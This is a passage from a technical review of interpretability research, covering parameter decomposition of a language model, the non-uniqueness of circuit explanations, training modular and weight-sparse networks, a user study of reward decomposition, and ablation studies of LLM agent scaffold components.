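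The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of standard transcoders. To test this, the researchers gave a language model several pieces of text, all but one of which activated the same subcomponent or latent, and asked it to find the exception. With equal numbers of active subcomponents and latents, the decomposition reproduced the MLPs' contribution better than standard transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same objectives.

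The decomposition's advantage was clearest in attention. One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so most researchers would call it a "previous token" head. The decomposition traced this behaviour to two subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, which together determine how much attention goes to each earlier token. Both subcomponents extend across several heads. Removing the query subcomponent reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had put much attention on them, whereas disabling the one head would have removed only part of the mechanism.

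Other attention subcomponents are harder to describe on their own. One responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only if another subcomponent has responded to "it" or "there" earlier in the text, as in "there is". Its function involves the other subcomponent, so it isn't separable in the strict sense.

### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that matter for this one prediction and kept 150 of them. They then estimated how strongly each subcomponent $c'$ affects a later one $c$ directly:

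$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly a subcomponent responds to its input, and the asterisk means the derivative leaves out effects that pass through other subcomponents.

Two routes through the network contribute most to the prediction of "her". The first carries information about gender. Subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and the last layer's attention copies the result to the position of "lost", where it raises the logit of "her". Removing the attention subcomponent that writes this result changes the model's top prediction to "his". In the second route, subcomponents in the first and third layers' MLPs detect that "lost" is a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

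The researchers then repeated the search without random or adversarial removals, requiring only that the model still predict "her" with everything else switched off. Just six subcomponents were enough, nearly all from the same two routes.

| Treatment of all other subcomponents | Probability of "her" with 150 kept | Probability of "her" with 6 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Reduced by random amounts | 0.999 | 0.969 |
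| Reduced by an adversary | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

With six subcomponents, the model predicts "her" more confidently than the intact model does, which suggests that something is missing. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six can produce the word but can't suppress pathways that favour other words. An adversary can leave those pathways on while removing whatever normally suppresses them.

They think much circuit research has the same problem, because researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it in one fixed way. If they're right, many published circuits are sufficient for a behaviour but leave out much of what the intact model does to produce it. The six subcomponents are still informative, since they show the main routes and make the model predict "her" after "The lady lost".

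The corresponding search for "The prince lost his" also found six subcomponents. The four that carry gender information respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They take this as a hint that the model treats male pronouns as the default unless something contradicts them.

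Even the version with 150 subcomponents is only a partial explanation. It shows how strongly one part influences another on a single sentence, but nobody could calculate the model's output from it, and the researchers don't attempt to interpret all 150 parts. They also say they have no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and that the frequency penalty is only a stand-in.

To test whether the subcomponents are useful, the researchers edited one by hand. It responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it writes so that the model would predict "o" next and complete a surprised face. The edit worked, but a small adjustment to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, had fewer side effects. When trained on only ten examples, the adjustment did better than the hand edit on nearby text but not on the rest of the dataset. The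 researchers admit that they picked this task because the model has several subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

### Parts that are always in use

The method separates mechanisms by finding inputs on which the model needs one but not another, so it may fail for mechanisms that the model uses nearly all the time. This could be a serious limitation for language model agents, because a mechanism that tracks the agent's goal, for example, might be active on most tokens of a task.

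A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a matrix copies two numbers, $a$ and $b$. One decomposition has one part that copies $a$ and another that copies $b$. A second decomposition has one part that writes the average, $(a+b)/2$, in both places, and another that adds half the difference, $(a-b)/2$, to the first place and subtracts it from the second. Both decompositions add up to $(a,b)$. When $b$ is zero, the first needs only one part and the second needs both, so the first scores better on the training objective. If neither number is ever zero and the model's output always depends on both, each decomposition uses two parts on every input, and the objective gives no basis for choosing between them.

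The method can find parts that are nearly always in use, such as the two "previous token" subcomponents, which were causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. In principle, it can also separate two frequent mechanisms as long as they aren't active on exactly the same tokens, because separating them lowers the training loss. Whether the optimisation would succeed in practice is less certain, because if two mechanisms differ on only one token in a thousand, separating them lowers the loss only slightly. Separating many such mechanisms in the same layer would be harder still.

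### Several explanations for one network

The example of copying two numbers also raises the possibility that a network has no single correct decomposition. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this for circuits in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit in it.

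With the rest of the network removed, 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly. On average, a circuit's activity fitted 536 different interpretations of which logical operations, such as "and" and "or", its neurons could be carrying out. That makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. A network could compute XOR as "either input but not both", for example, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined 159 ways of matching steps to neurons. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than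 one candidate.

A network that computes only one logical function may have unusually many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to about four. Language models have to do far more with their weights, which could reduce the number further. But the number also rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

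A better reply is that these tests are too lenient. Méloux and colleagues removed everything outside a circuit at once, and the six subcomponents for "her" passed the same kind of test. Parameter decomposition also requires the parts to add up to the original weights and the predictions to hold under other combinations of removals. Many of the 85 circuits would probably fail such a test. But Méloux and colleagues didn't apply their search to parameter decompositions, so we don't know how many explanations would remain. The redundant maze agent shows that even the stricter rule can leave a choice between explanations.

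Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to edit a network could likewise use either of two explanations that predict the same result for every edit. But someone who wants to know whether an agent compared two plans before acting needs more than matching predictions if only one explanation includes the comparison.

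## Training agents to have separate modules

Searching a trained network for its parts is difficult and can give several answers. An alternative is to train the network to have separate parts from the start. This would be unnecessary if ordinary training already produced separate modules.

### Whether modules form on their own

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the weights that a trained network needs for one part of its task. They froze the network's weights and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each one. Weight $i$ stays with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number $l_i$ into a probability, and training adjusts these numbers to minimise

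$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{subtask}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The first term is the masked network's loss on the subtask, and the second penalizes keeping weights that the subtask doesn't need. The remaining weights are the candidate module. Inverting the mask deletes these weights and keeps all the others, which lesions the whole module at once.

Csordás and colleagues expected a modular network to use different weights for different functions and to reuse the same weights whenever it performs the same function.

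In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, with an extra input to select the operation. The networks separated the two operations to some extent, sharing many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in the middle. When only the weights for one operation remained, a simple feedforward network tended to perform that operation even if the input selected the other. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were less separate.

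In another task, the networks had to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They could have reused one adder for both, but they learned addition twice. Deleting the weights for the first sum reduced its accuracy to 20% in the feedforward network and 2% in the recurrent one, while accuracy on the second sum stayed at 94% and 100%, respectively. Deleting the weights for the second sum had the reverse effect. This is a double dissociation between two sets of weights with the same function, so even a clean double dissociation doesn't show that two parts do different things.

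Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network has to route different numbers to the same adder without changing how the numbers are represented. An ordinary network has to use the same weights to route data and to transform it.

They found a similar lack of reuse in networks that had learned to translate every combination of commands, such as "jump twice", into actions. They then trained masks on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other commands still appeared in combinations. The masked networks did much worse on combinations that included "jump", so the masks must have removed weights needed specifically for those combinations. A network with one general rule for "twice" would have kept it, because the other commands needed it too.

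### A penalty on long connections

If separate modules don't reliably form by themselves, training can encourage them. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this with small game-playing agents on three tasks. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal on a 4 by 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The second was a three-dimensional version of the first, and in the third the agent had to choose the correct key out of two and go to it. The agents received the positions of objects relative to themselves, and each action moved them one square along one axis.

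The policy networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The researchers gave every neuron a position on a plane, with each layer in its own row, and added a penalty that increases with the length of a connection:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc}\sum_{i,j}\log\bigl((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\bigr), \qquad d_{ij}=\sqrt{(x_j-x_i)^2+(y_j-y_i)^2}$$

The sum covers all pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two neurons, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda_{cc}$ sets the strength of the penalty. Distances range from 1, for a neuron directly above another, to about 1.41. The constant $d_s$ is 0.95, which keeps the penalty on the shortest connections very small. A weight of 1 adds about 0.05 to the sum at the shortest distance and 0.38 at the longest, nearly eight times as much.

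Because of the logarithm, the penalty is smaller for a few strong connections than for many weak ones with the same total weight. Over the longest distance, two weights of 1 together add 0.76 to the penalty, while a single weight of 2 adds 0.66. A standard penalty on the total size of the weights would be the same in both cases.

Some useful connections start out long only because their neurons happen to be far apart, so the training procedure moves neurons from time to time. In each layer, it takes the ten neurons with the strongest connections and swaps each with whichever neighbour in the layer reduces the penalty most. A swap changes the length of the connections but not what the network computes. Late in training, the researchers deleted the weakest weights and continued training without the penalty.

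They found the modules automatically by adapting the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding closely connected groups in a network. Their version groups the neurons twice, once by their weights and once by how closely their activity is correlated. It then merges neighbouring groups from the first grouping as long as this raises the sum of two scores. The first, isolation, is the share of the weight attached to a group's neurons that stays inside the group. The second measures how well the two groupings agree, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

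As the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.15, average isolation increased from 0.78 to 0.95 and average agreement from 0.24 to 0.83. The increase in agreement matters because correlated activity, unlike connection strength, is at least some evidence about what the neurons do.

### One module for each axis

The networks consistently developed one module for each axis of movement. In the three-dimensional task, one module received mostly vertical positions and controlled the actions "up" and "down", and the other two did the same for the other axes. To test these functions, Soligo and colleagues disabled each module in turn by setting all its parameters to −50, then ran the agent for 10,000 episodes.

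| Module disabled | Forward or backward moves | Left or right moves | Up or down moves | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 43% | 21% | 77% |
| Forward/backward | 6% | 53% | 41% | 40% |
| Left/right | 71% | 6% | 23% | 45% |
| Up/down | 71% | 23% | 6% | 53% |

Each intervention nearly eliminated movement along one axis. But each module includes the output neurons for its own actions, so large negative values would probably suppress those actions whatever the module computes.

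Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module is more informative. In an agent for the key task, doing this to the up/down module made 99% of the agent's moves up or down, and its success rate fell from 94% to 14%. We would expect this if the module normally steers the agent towards the key and the reversed module steers it away, so that the agent keeps walking into a wall.

Soligo and colleagues also report that disabling a module didn't make the remaining actions more likely to end in failure, and conclude that the other modules could still make good decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their counts imply that the agent made about 25 moves per episode without its forward/backward module, compared with fewer than three before. Each move was therefore less likely to end the episode in failure, even though the share of episodes that failed rose from 23% to 60%.

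In the key task, both modules kept using one input, the identity of the target key, at every penalty strength, because each needs it to steer towards the right key. Isolation in this task reached only 0.82 at the strongest penalty.

### What separation costs

At the penalty where modules first appeared, success rates fell by an average of 11.4% in the flat obstacle task and 12.5% in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8% in the key task. Much larger penalties caused performance to collapse.

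Separating the modules may reduce performance more on one task than the other because of the tasks themselves. A step to the right causes a collision only if an obstacle is one square to the right and in the same row. A left/right module that receives only horizontal positions can't distinguish this obstacle from one in another row. As the penalty increased, the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, which fits this explanation. By contrast, an agent can approach a key one axis at a time. If this is right, separating an agent's modules reduces performance only slightly when the task itself splits into independent parts, and more when it doesn't.

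A small loss may also mean that the modules are not very separate. One agent trained on the key task with a penalty of 0.02 succeeded in 99% of episodes, but disabling its left/right module reduced left and right moves only from 50% to 28%. Another agent, trained with a penalty of 0.12, succeeded in 94% of episodes, and disabling its left/right module reduced those moves from 49% to 3%.

These tasks also make separate modules easier to learn, because the inputs are coordinates, already divided by axis, and every action belongs to one axis. An agent that learned from screen images would have to learn this division too. Soligo and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept and expect modules to be less independent in complex tasks.

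Training with this method took only 17% longer, and the final networks had at most about a tenth as many parameters as ordinary ones. On the video game Pong, where the player moves along a single axis, the method produced one small module instead of several. Its connections showed that the agent relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. This worked well in training because the opponent always followed the ball, but it would fail against an opponent with a different strategy. Other researchers had already found this flaw in Pong agents. Soligo and colleagues fixed it by training new agents without that input, and these still learned to win every point.

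### Language models with very few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* applied a related idea to language models. Researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. The method relies on the idea that a neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations. It doesn't penalise distance or specify any modules.

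To see whether this worked, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

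The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the model's prediction. Even this circuit isn't isolated, since its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network.

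Another explanation led researchers to predict a mistake. A model determines whether to close one list or two nested ones by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model omit the second closing bracket. The researchers confirmed this in the full model and found the same weakness in dense models of similar ability.

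The drawbacks are far greater than in the grid worlds. For a given total number of weights, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Adding weights while keeping the same number of nonzero ones improves both prediction and interpretability, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still lists both problems.

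The researchers suggest two ways to get around the extra compute that sparse models need. One is to train a sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

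Limiting how many neurons are active may take less computing power than limiting how many weights exist. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Another language model described what each neuron responded to, then used the description to guess which new passages would activate it. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for chance. The sparse model's MLP layers were eight times as wide as the dense model's, which is much less demanding than a hundredfold increase in computing power. But the model had only five layers and was trained on very simple text, and the experiment limited active neurons rather than the connections between them.

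### When tidy parts are misleading

Parts that look separate could also give people false confidence. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar sparse models and in most cases also found smaller circuits, but some of them misrepresented how the model worked.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn, predicting "is" after a sentence opening about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. Choosing between "he" and "she", which the model does do, took about 10. If a search can find a small circuit for a nonsensical task, finding one for a sensible task is weaker evidence than it appears.

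Another test used sentence openings such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should complete with a pronoun for the first person. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The full model got 81% of sentences right when both names had the same gender, which it couldn't do with this shortcut. But in many of 77 runs, the search found a circuit that used the shortcut and almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

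Drori blames the method used to find circuits rather than sparse training. These experiments also set removed nodes to zero, while the OpenAI researchers replaced them with averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuits would also have been larger, with around 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". Nobody seems to have checked whether the sixteenfold difference would hold under a stricter test of faithfulness.

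Masks like those of Csordás and colleagues have the same weakness. Drori notes that earlier researchers found masks that make networks with random weights perform well on image tasks. A mask can therefore create an ability that the network didn't have. Inverted masks are better evidence because they show which abilities the network loses.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when the removal would matter, and tested each rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. This supports the claim that sparse training makes weights easier to interpret, although most of the nonzero weights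 still had no short explanation.

Making a network sparse after training seems to help less. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it further to recover its accuracy. The weights became much more modular, but the circuits for recognising particular classes of object involved slightly more nodes than before and overlapped at least as much. A network can therefore have well-separated groups of connections without having separate functions. Zhang also cites earlier work on toy networks with built-in modules, in which the modules specialised only when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

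The objection that imposing modules is too inefficient for large models is convincing for current weight-sparse training. Imposed modules can also be misleading, but this objection applies mainly when researchers infer function from how parts are connected or from a small circuit. Direct interventions, like those on the navigation modules, can catch such mistakes. They become harder to interpret as tasks grow more complex, because the effect of disabling a module may be less obvious than the loss of movement along one axis.

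### Whether people understand a divided agent better

Most of these experiments measure sizes, connections or scores. Whether people understand the resulting agent is a separate question, and a user study from 2019 examined it for an agent whose value estimate was divided by type of reward. This method is called reward decomposition:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each $Q_c(s,a)$ is the part of the expected return $Q(s,a)$ that comes from one type of reward. For example, the expected return might include 100 points from destroying an enemy fort and −40 from damage to friendly forts. An ordinary agent would output only the total, 60.

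Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game in which the agent chose which of four objects to attack. The agent used a separate neural network to predict each of six types of reward. Each network's output has an intuitive meaning, as Lipton's decomposability requires, but the networks aren't fully separable because each one predicts future rewards given how the whole agent behaves. Removing one would change the agent's choices, and the other five would be predicting the results of a policy the agent no longer follows.

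The study had 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course or were majoring in computer science. Everyone saw the game and the agent's actions, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw bars showing the six rewards the agent predicted for each action. A third saw saliency maps instead, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's predictions, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

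Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither ($p = 0.005$). Neither explanation alone significantly improved descriptions compared with no explanation. When the researchers combined the groups, participants who saw reward bars did better than those who didn't ($p = 0.012$), while the difference for saliency maps was less clear ($p = 0.086$).

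The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent that a single total would have hidden. The agent predicted large penalties for attacking friendly units, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned to predict these penalties while it was still trying random actions, which sometimes hit friendly units, and it kept predicting them after the random actions stopped. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

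Explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's next action, and no group improved over the session. On three of the 14 decisions, participants who saw both explanations made the worst predictions and those who saw neither made the best. Some participants who saw both said there was too much information, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

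The scoring of participants' answers may have favoured those who saw the reward bars. Participants got credit for saying that the agent tried to maximise its score, and the researchers had told those who saw the bars that they showed the agent's predicted future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this goal, 36 had seen the bars.

All four groups watched the same divided agent, so Anderson and colleagues tested whether it helps to show people the parts, not whether dividing the agent makes it easier to understand. No group saw a single bar for the total predicted reward, so some of the benefit might come from seeing any prediction at all. A more direct test would compare how well people understand a divided agent and an ordinary one that plays equally well. Soligo and colleagues didn't test their modules on users, though they suggest future studies should.

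## Switching the parts of language model agents on and off

Designers of language model agents rarely have to train separate modules, because the scaffold around the model already has named parts, such as a planner or a memory. Ablating these parts by changing the agent's configuration requires no retraining, so testing every combination of four or five parts is practical.

### One question and five parts

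Suppose a user asks which country the architect of a city's concert hall was born in. A language model on its own has to answer from what it learned in training and may guess. Tool use lets it request a search. The scaffold's control code runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. One search finds the architect's name, a second finds her birthplace, and the model submits its answer.

The other parts organise this work. Planning makes the model set out at the start that it must find the name first and the birthplace second. Memory keeps the name available once the search results have become long. Structured reasoning makes the model write down at each step what evidence it has and what is missing. Reflection makes it check whether the last search helped, which might reveal that it found a concert hall in a different city.

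In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested these five parts, each a few hundred characters of instructions in the prompt. The memory part is an instruction to keep track of confirmed facts and missing information, and it stores nothing itself. Switching it off removes only the instruction, and the model may keep track of the facts anyway. Of the five, only the tool instructions connect the model to something outside it.

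Other scaffolds separate the parts more clearly. In CapaBench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark for their four modules, each module is a separate call to a language model with its own instructions. The planner writes a list of steps, which becomes part of the prompt for the reasoning and action modules.

### Giving one role to a stronger model

Yang and colleagues tried nine test models in place of the small default Llama model, in every combination of roles, on more than 1,500 tasks. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The last four columns are Shapley values in percentage points, which add up to the total gain in each row, apart from rounding.

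| Task | Llama in all roles | Claude in all roles | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 26.3% | 32.4% | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 |
| Planning a trip | 58.7% | 71.9% | 0.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | −0.6 |
| Ordering flight tickets | 19.9% | 62.9% | 0.3 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Theorem proving | 5.5% | 85.3% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
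| Robot cooperation | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |
| Using an operating system | 1.0% | 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |

The action module contributed most in theorem proving, where a single syntax error ruins a formal proof. In operating system tasks, the agent has to find out what it needs by running commands and reading the results, so deciding what to do next matters more than writing the command. A better reflection module added little on any task. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model often can't identify the cause of its own mistake without new information.

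These Shapley values depend on the model as well as the role it fills. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters filled the action role in ticket ordering, its Shapley value was −27.5 points. With this model in all four roles, the agent scored 1.6%, compared with 19.9% for the small model.

One check supports using the Shapley values to measure how well a model does each job. Yang and colleagues collected 2,180 single steps from algebra problems, had the test models respond to each step, and asked another language model to grade the responses. The grades correlated with the Shapley values at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action.

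They also used the Shapley values to build mixed teams, with the best model in each role. These teams beat every model working alone in four of the seven task groups. In mathematics, however, the mixed team scored 83.8%, while Qwen2.5-32B alone scored 86.6%. The Shapley values came from teams that combined one test model with Llama, so they don't necessarily predict how well two test models will work together.

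### Replacing a part and removing it

In algebra, using Claude only as the planner lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, although Yang and colleagues describe this as an improvement. Using it for both planning and action raised the rate to 63.2%. Every configuration included a plan, however, and removing it could have a very different effect.

Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks without a plan, 50% with a weak model's plans and 52% with a strong model's plans. Replacing the weak planner with the strong one gains only 2 percentage points, while removing the weak planner loses 30, so the replacement understates how much the agent depends on planning. Replacement can also overstate a module's value. If an agent solves 50% of its tasks without reflection, 40% with a weak model's misleading reflections and 48% with a strong model's, replacing the weak model with the strong one gains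 8 points, even though the agent would do best without reflection.

The measured value of a module depends on the default model. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default in the robot tasks, 92% of pairs of test models kept the same order for reasoning. Only 58% did for reflection, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Thirty-two combinations of instructions

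Liu's study does remove parts, because switching one off deletes its instructions from the prompt. Liu tested all $2^5 = 32$ combinations on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, like the one about the architect. The agent had up to four steps per question. Liu scored the words in each answer using F1, which is 1 if they match the correct answer exactly and 0 if none of them do.

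For the most important combinations, Liu ran Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions with each of ten random seeds. It averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. Tools alone did better on eight of the ten seeds ($p = 0.023$). The result is only just significant ($p = 0.046$) without the seed on which Liu first noticed the difference.

Adding a single part to the tools usually made little difference. The average was 0.227 with memory, 0.222 with planning and 0.215 with structured reasoning, none significantly lower than with tools alone. Reflection significantly lowered it, to 0.193. Larger combinations tended to do worse, but tools with both structured reasoning and reflection still averaged 0.220.

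The pattern was different on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The agent solved 43% of the problems with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, 24% with all five parts, and 22% with tools alone. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 problems.

| Part | Shapley value on HotpotQA | Shapley value on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.028 | 0.023 |
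| Reflection | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | 0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The value for tool use is probably too high, because the tool-use instructions also cover how to submit an answer, so agents without them lack more than a search function. On GSM8K, the five values add up to 0.24, the full agent's score, so the agent with none of the parts scored zero. This may be partly because it couldn't submit an answer in the expected form.

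Planning has a negative value on both benchmarks. This may not hold for longer tasks, since a plan has little time to help when the agent has only four steps. Liu acknowledges that planning and memory might do better with more steps.

Extra instructions also make the prompt longer, which could by itself hurt performance. To test this, Liu replaced the parts with meaningless text of the same length. Agents with two real parts scored 0.198, and agents with padding scored 0.031. Liu concludes that length isn't the cause. But agents without tools also score about 0.031, so the padding seems to have replaced the tool instructions as well. Keeping the tool instructions and padding everything else would be a better test.

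### Larger models and the best of many subsets

Extra parts mostly helped when the model was larger. In a single run of all 32 combinations of parts, 14 of the 15 larger scaffolds that included tools beat tools alone with Llama 70B, but none did with Llama 8B. Adding reflection to tools raised the 70B model's score from 0.369 to 0.441 and lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072. The full set of parts scored 0.372 with the 70B model, less than tools and reflection.

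The scaffold hardly affected the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Liu tested eight combinations and reports scores between 0.395 and 0.398, but also reports that adding memory to one of them lowered its score by 5%, which is too large a drop to fit in that range. Liu interprets the results to mean that unnecessary instructions do less harm as models become more capable. This is plausible, but the three models differ in more than capability, and Liu repeated only the 8B runs.

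Liu emphasises that in every setting, some smaller scaffold matched or beat the full one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the full scaffold is being compared with the best of up to 31 others. If sixteen scaffolds all had a true accuracy of 30%, and each was tested independently on 100 problems, the best score would still average about 38%. The ten-seed comparison on HotpotQA avoids most of this problem because it repeatedly compares the same two scaffolds.

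### A good additive fit and some reversals

Liu draws two conclusions about interactions that are hard to reconcile. The first comes from fitting a formula without any interactions to the 32 HotpotQA scores of Llama 8B:

$$f(S) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $w_i$ is the fixed amount the part adds to or subtracts from the score. The formula accounts for 91.6% of the variation in the scores. It also predicts scores left out of the fit better than a formula with an extra term for every pair of parts. Liu infers that designers can judge the parts independently. Liu also concludes that a part can be harmful in one scaffold and helpful in another, so no general ranking of the parts is reliable.

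The formula fits well mostly because it captures the effect of tools. Agents with tools averaged 0.204 and agents without them 0.043, and this difference alone accounts for about 86% of the variation. The formula is much less useful for deciding what to add to an agent that already has tools, which is the choice a designer is likely to face. For an agent with planning, tools and structured reasoning, it predicts a score of 0.200, but the actual score was 0.147. This error of 0.05 is about as large as most of the differences between scaffolds with tools, so a formula can fit well overall and still miss interactions that matter.

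The evidence for the reversals is also weak. In the run that covered all 32 combinations, adding structured reasoning to the tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, while adding it to planning, tools and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Most of this reversal was probably noise, because over ten seeds the drop shrank to 0.018 and was no longer significant, and the four-part scaffold averaged only 0.170.

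When the agent had tools, structured reasoning and reflection also each seemed to help more when the other was present. In the single run, their interaction was $0.271 - 0.217 - 0.212 + 0.284 = 0.126$. With the ten-seed averages, it was $0.220 - 0.215 - 0.193 + 0.233 = 0.045$, about a third as large.

In 56% of 325 comparisons, Liu found that a part added more to a larger scaffold than to a smaller one contained in it. The uncertainty range is 43% to 66%, so Liu doesn't claim that this differs from chance. None of the 20 largest reversals was individually significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

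Liu also warns designers against adding parts one at a time and stopping when no further addition helps, claiming that on GSM8K they would stop at tools alone. The published scores contradict this claim, since adding reflection to tools raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the best result.

Parts of an agent can conflict, and the conflict can be easy to see in a transcript. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that queries a database and receives notes from a failed attempt. The notes contain stored facts, including the name of the table it needs, and a reflection on the failure, with an instruction to start by listing all the tables. In four of five attempts, the agent follows the reflection and lists the tables again, although it no longer needs to. The agent solved 58.8%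 of tasks in at least one of five attempts with reflection alone, and 52.9% with both kinds of notes. Those percentages equal 10 and 9 out of 17, so the difference may come from a single task.

An agent's score depends on how a part is worded as well as whether it is present. When Liu rewrote the instructions in three equivalent ways, the agent with only tools each time outscored the agent with every part, by between 3% and 20%, but the ranking of six scaffolds changed considerably between versions. In a preliminary test, rearranging the same instructions changed one scaffold's score by up to 62%. A result about "planning" in such an agent therefore depends partly on the wording and position of one paragraph in the prompt.

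### Swapping two trained specialists

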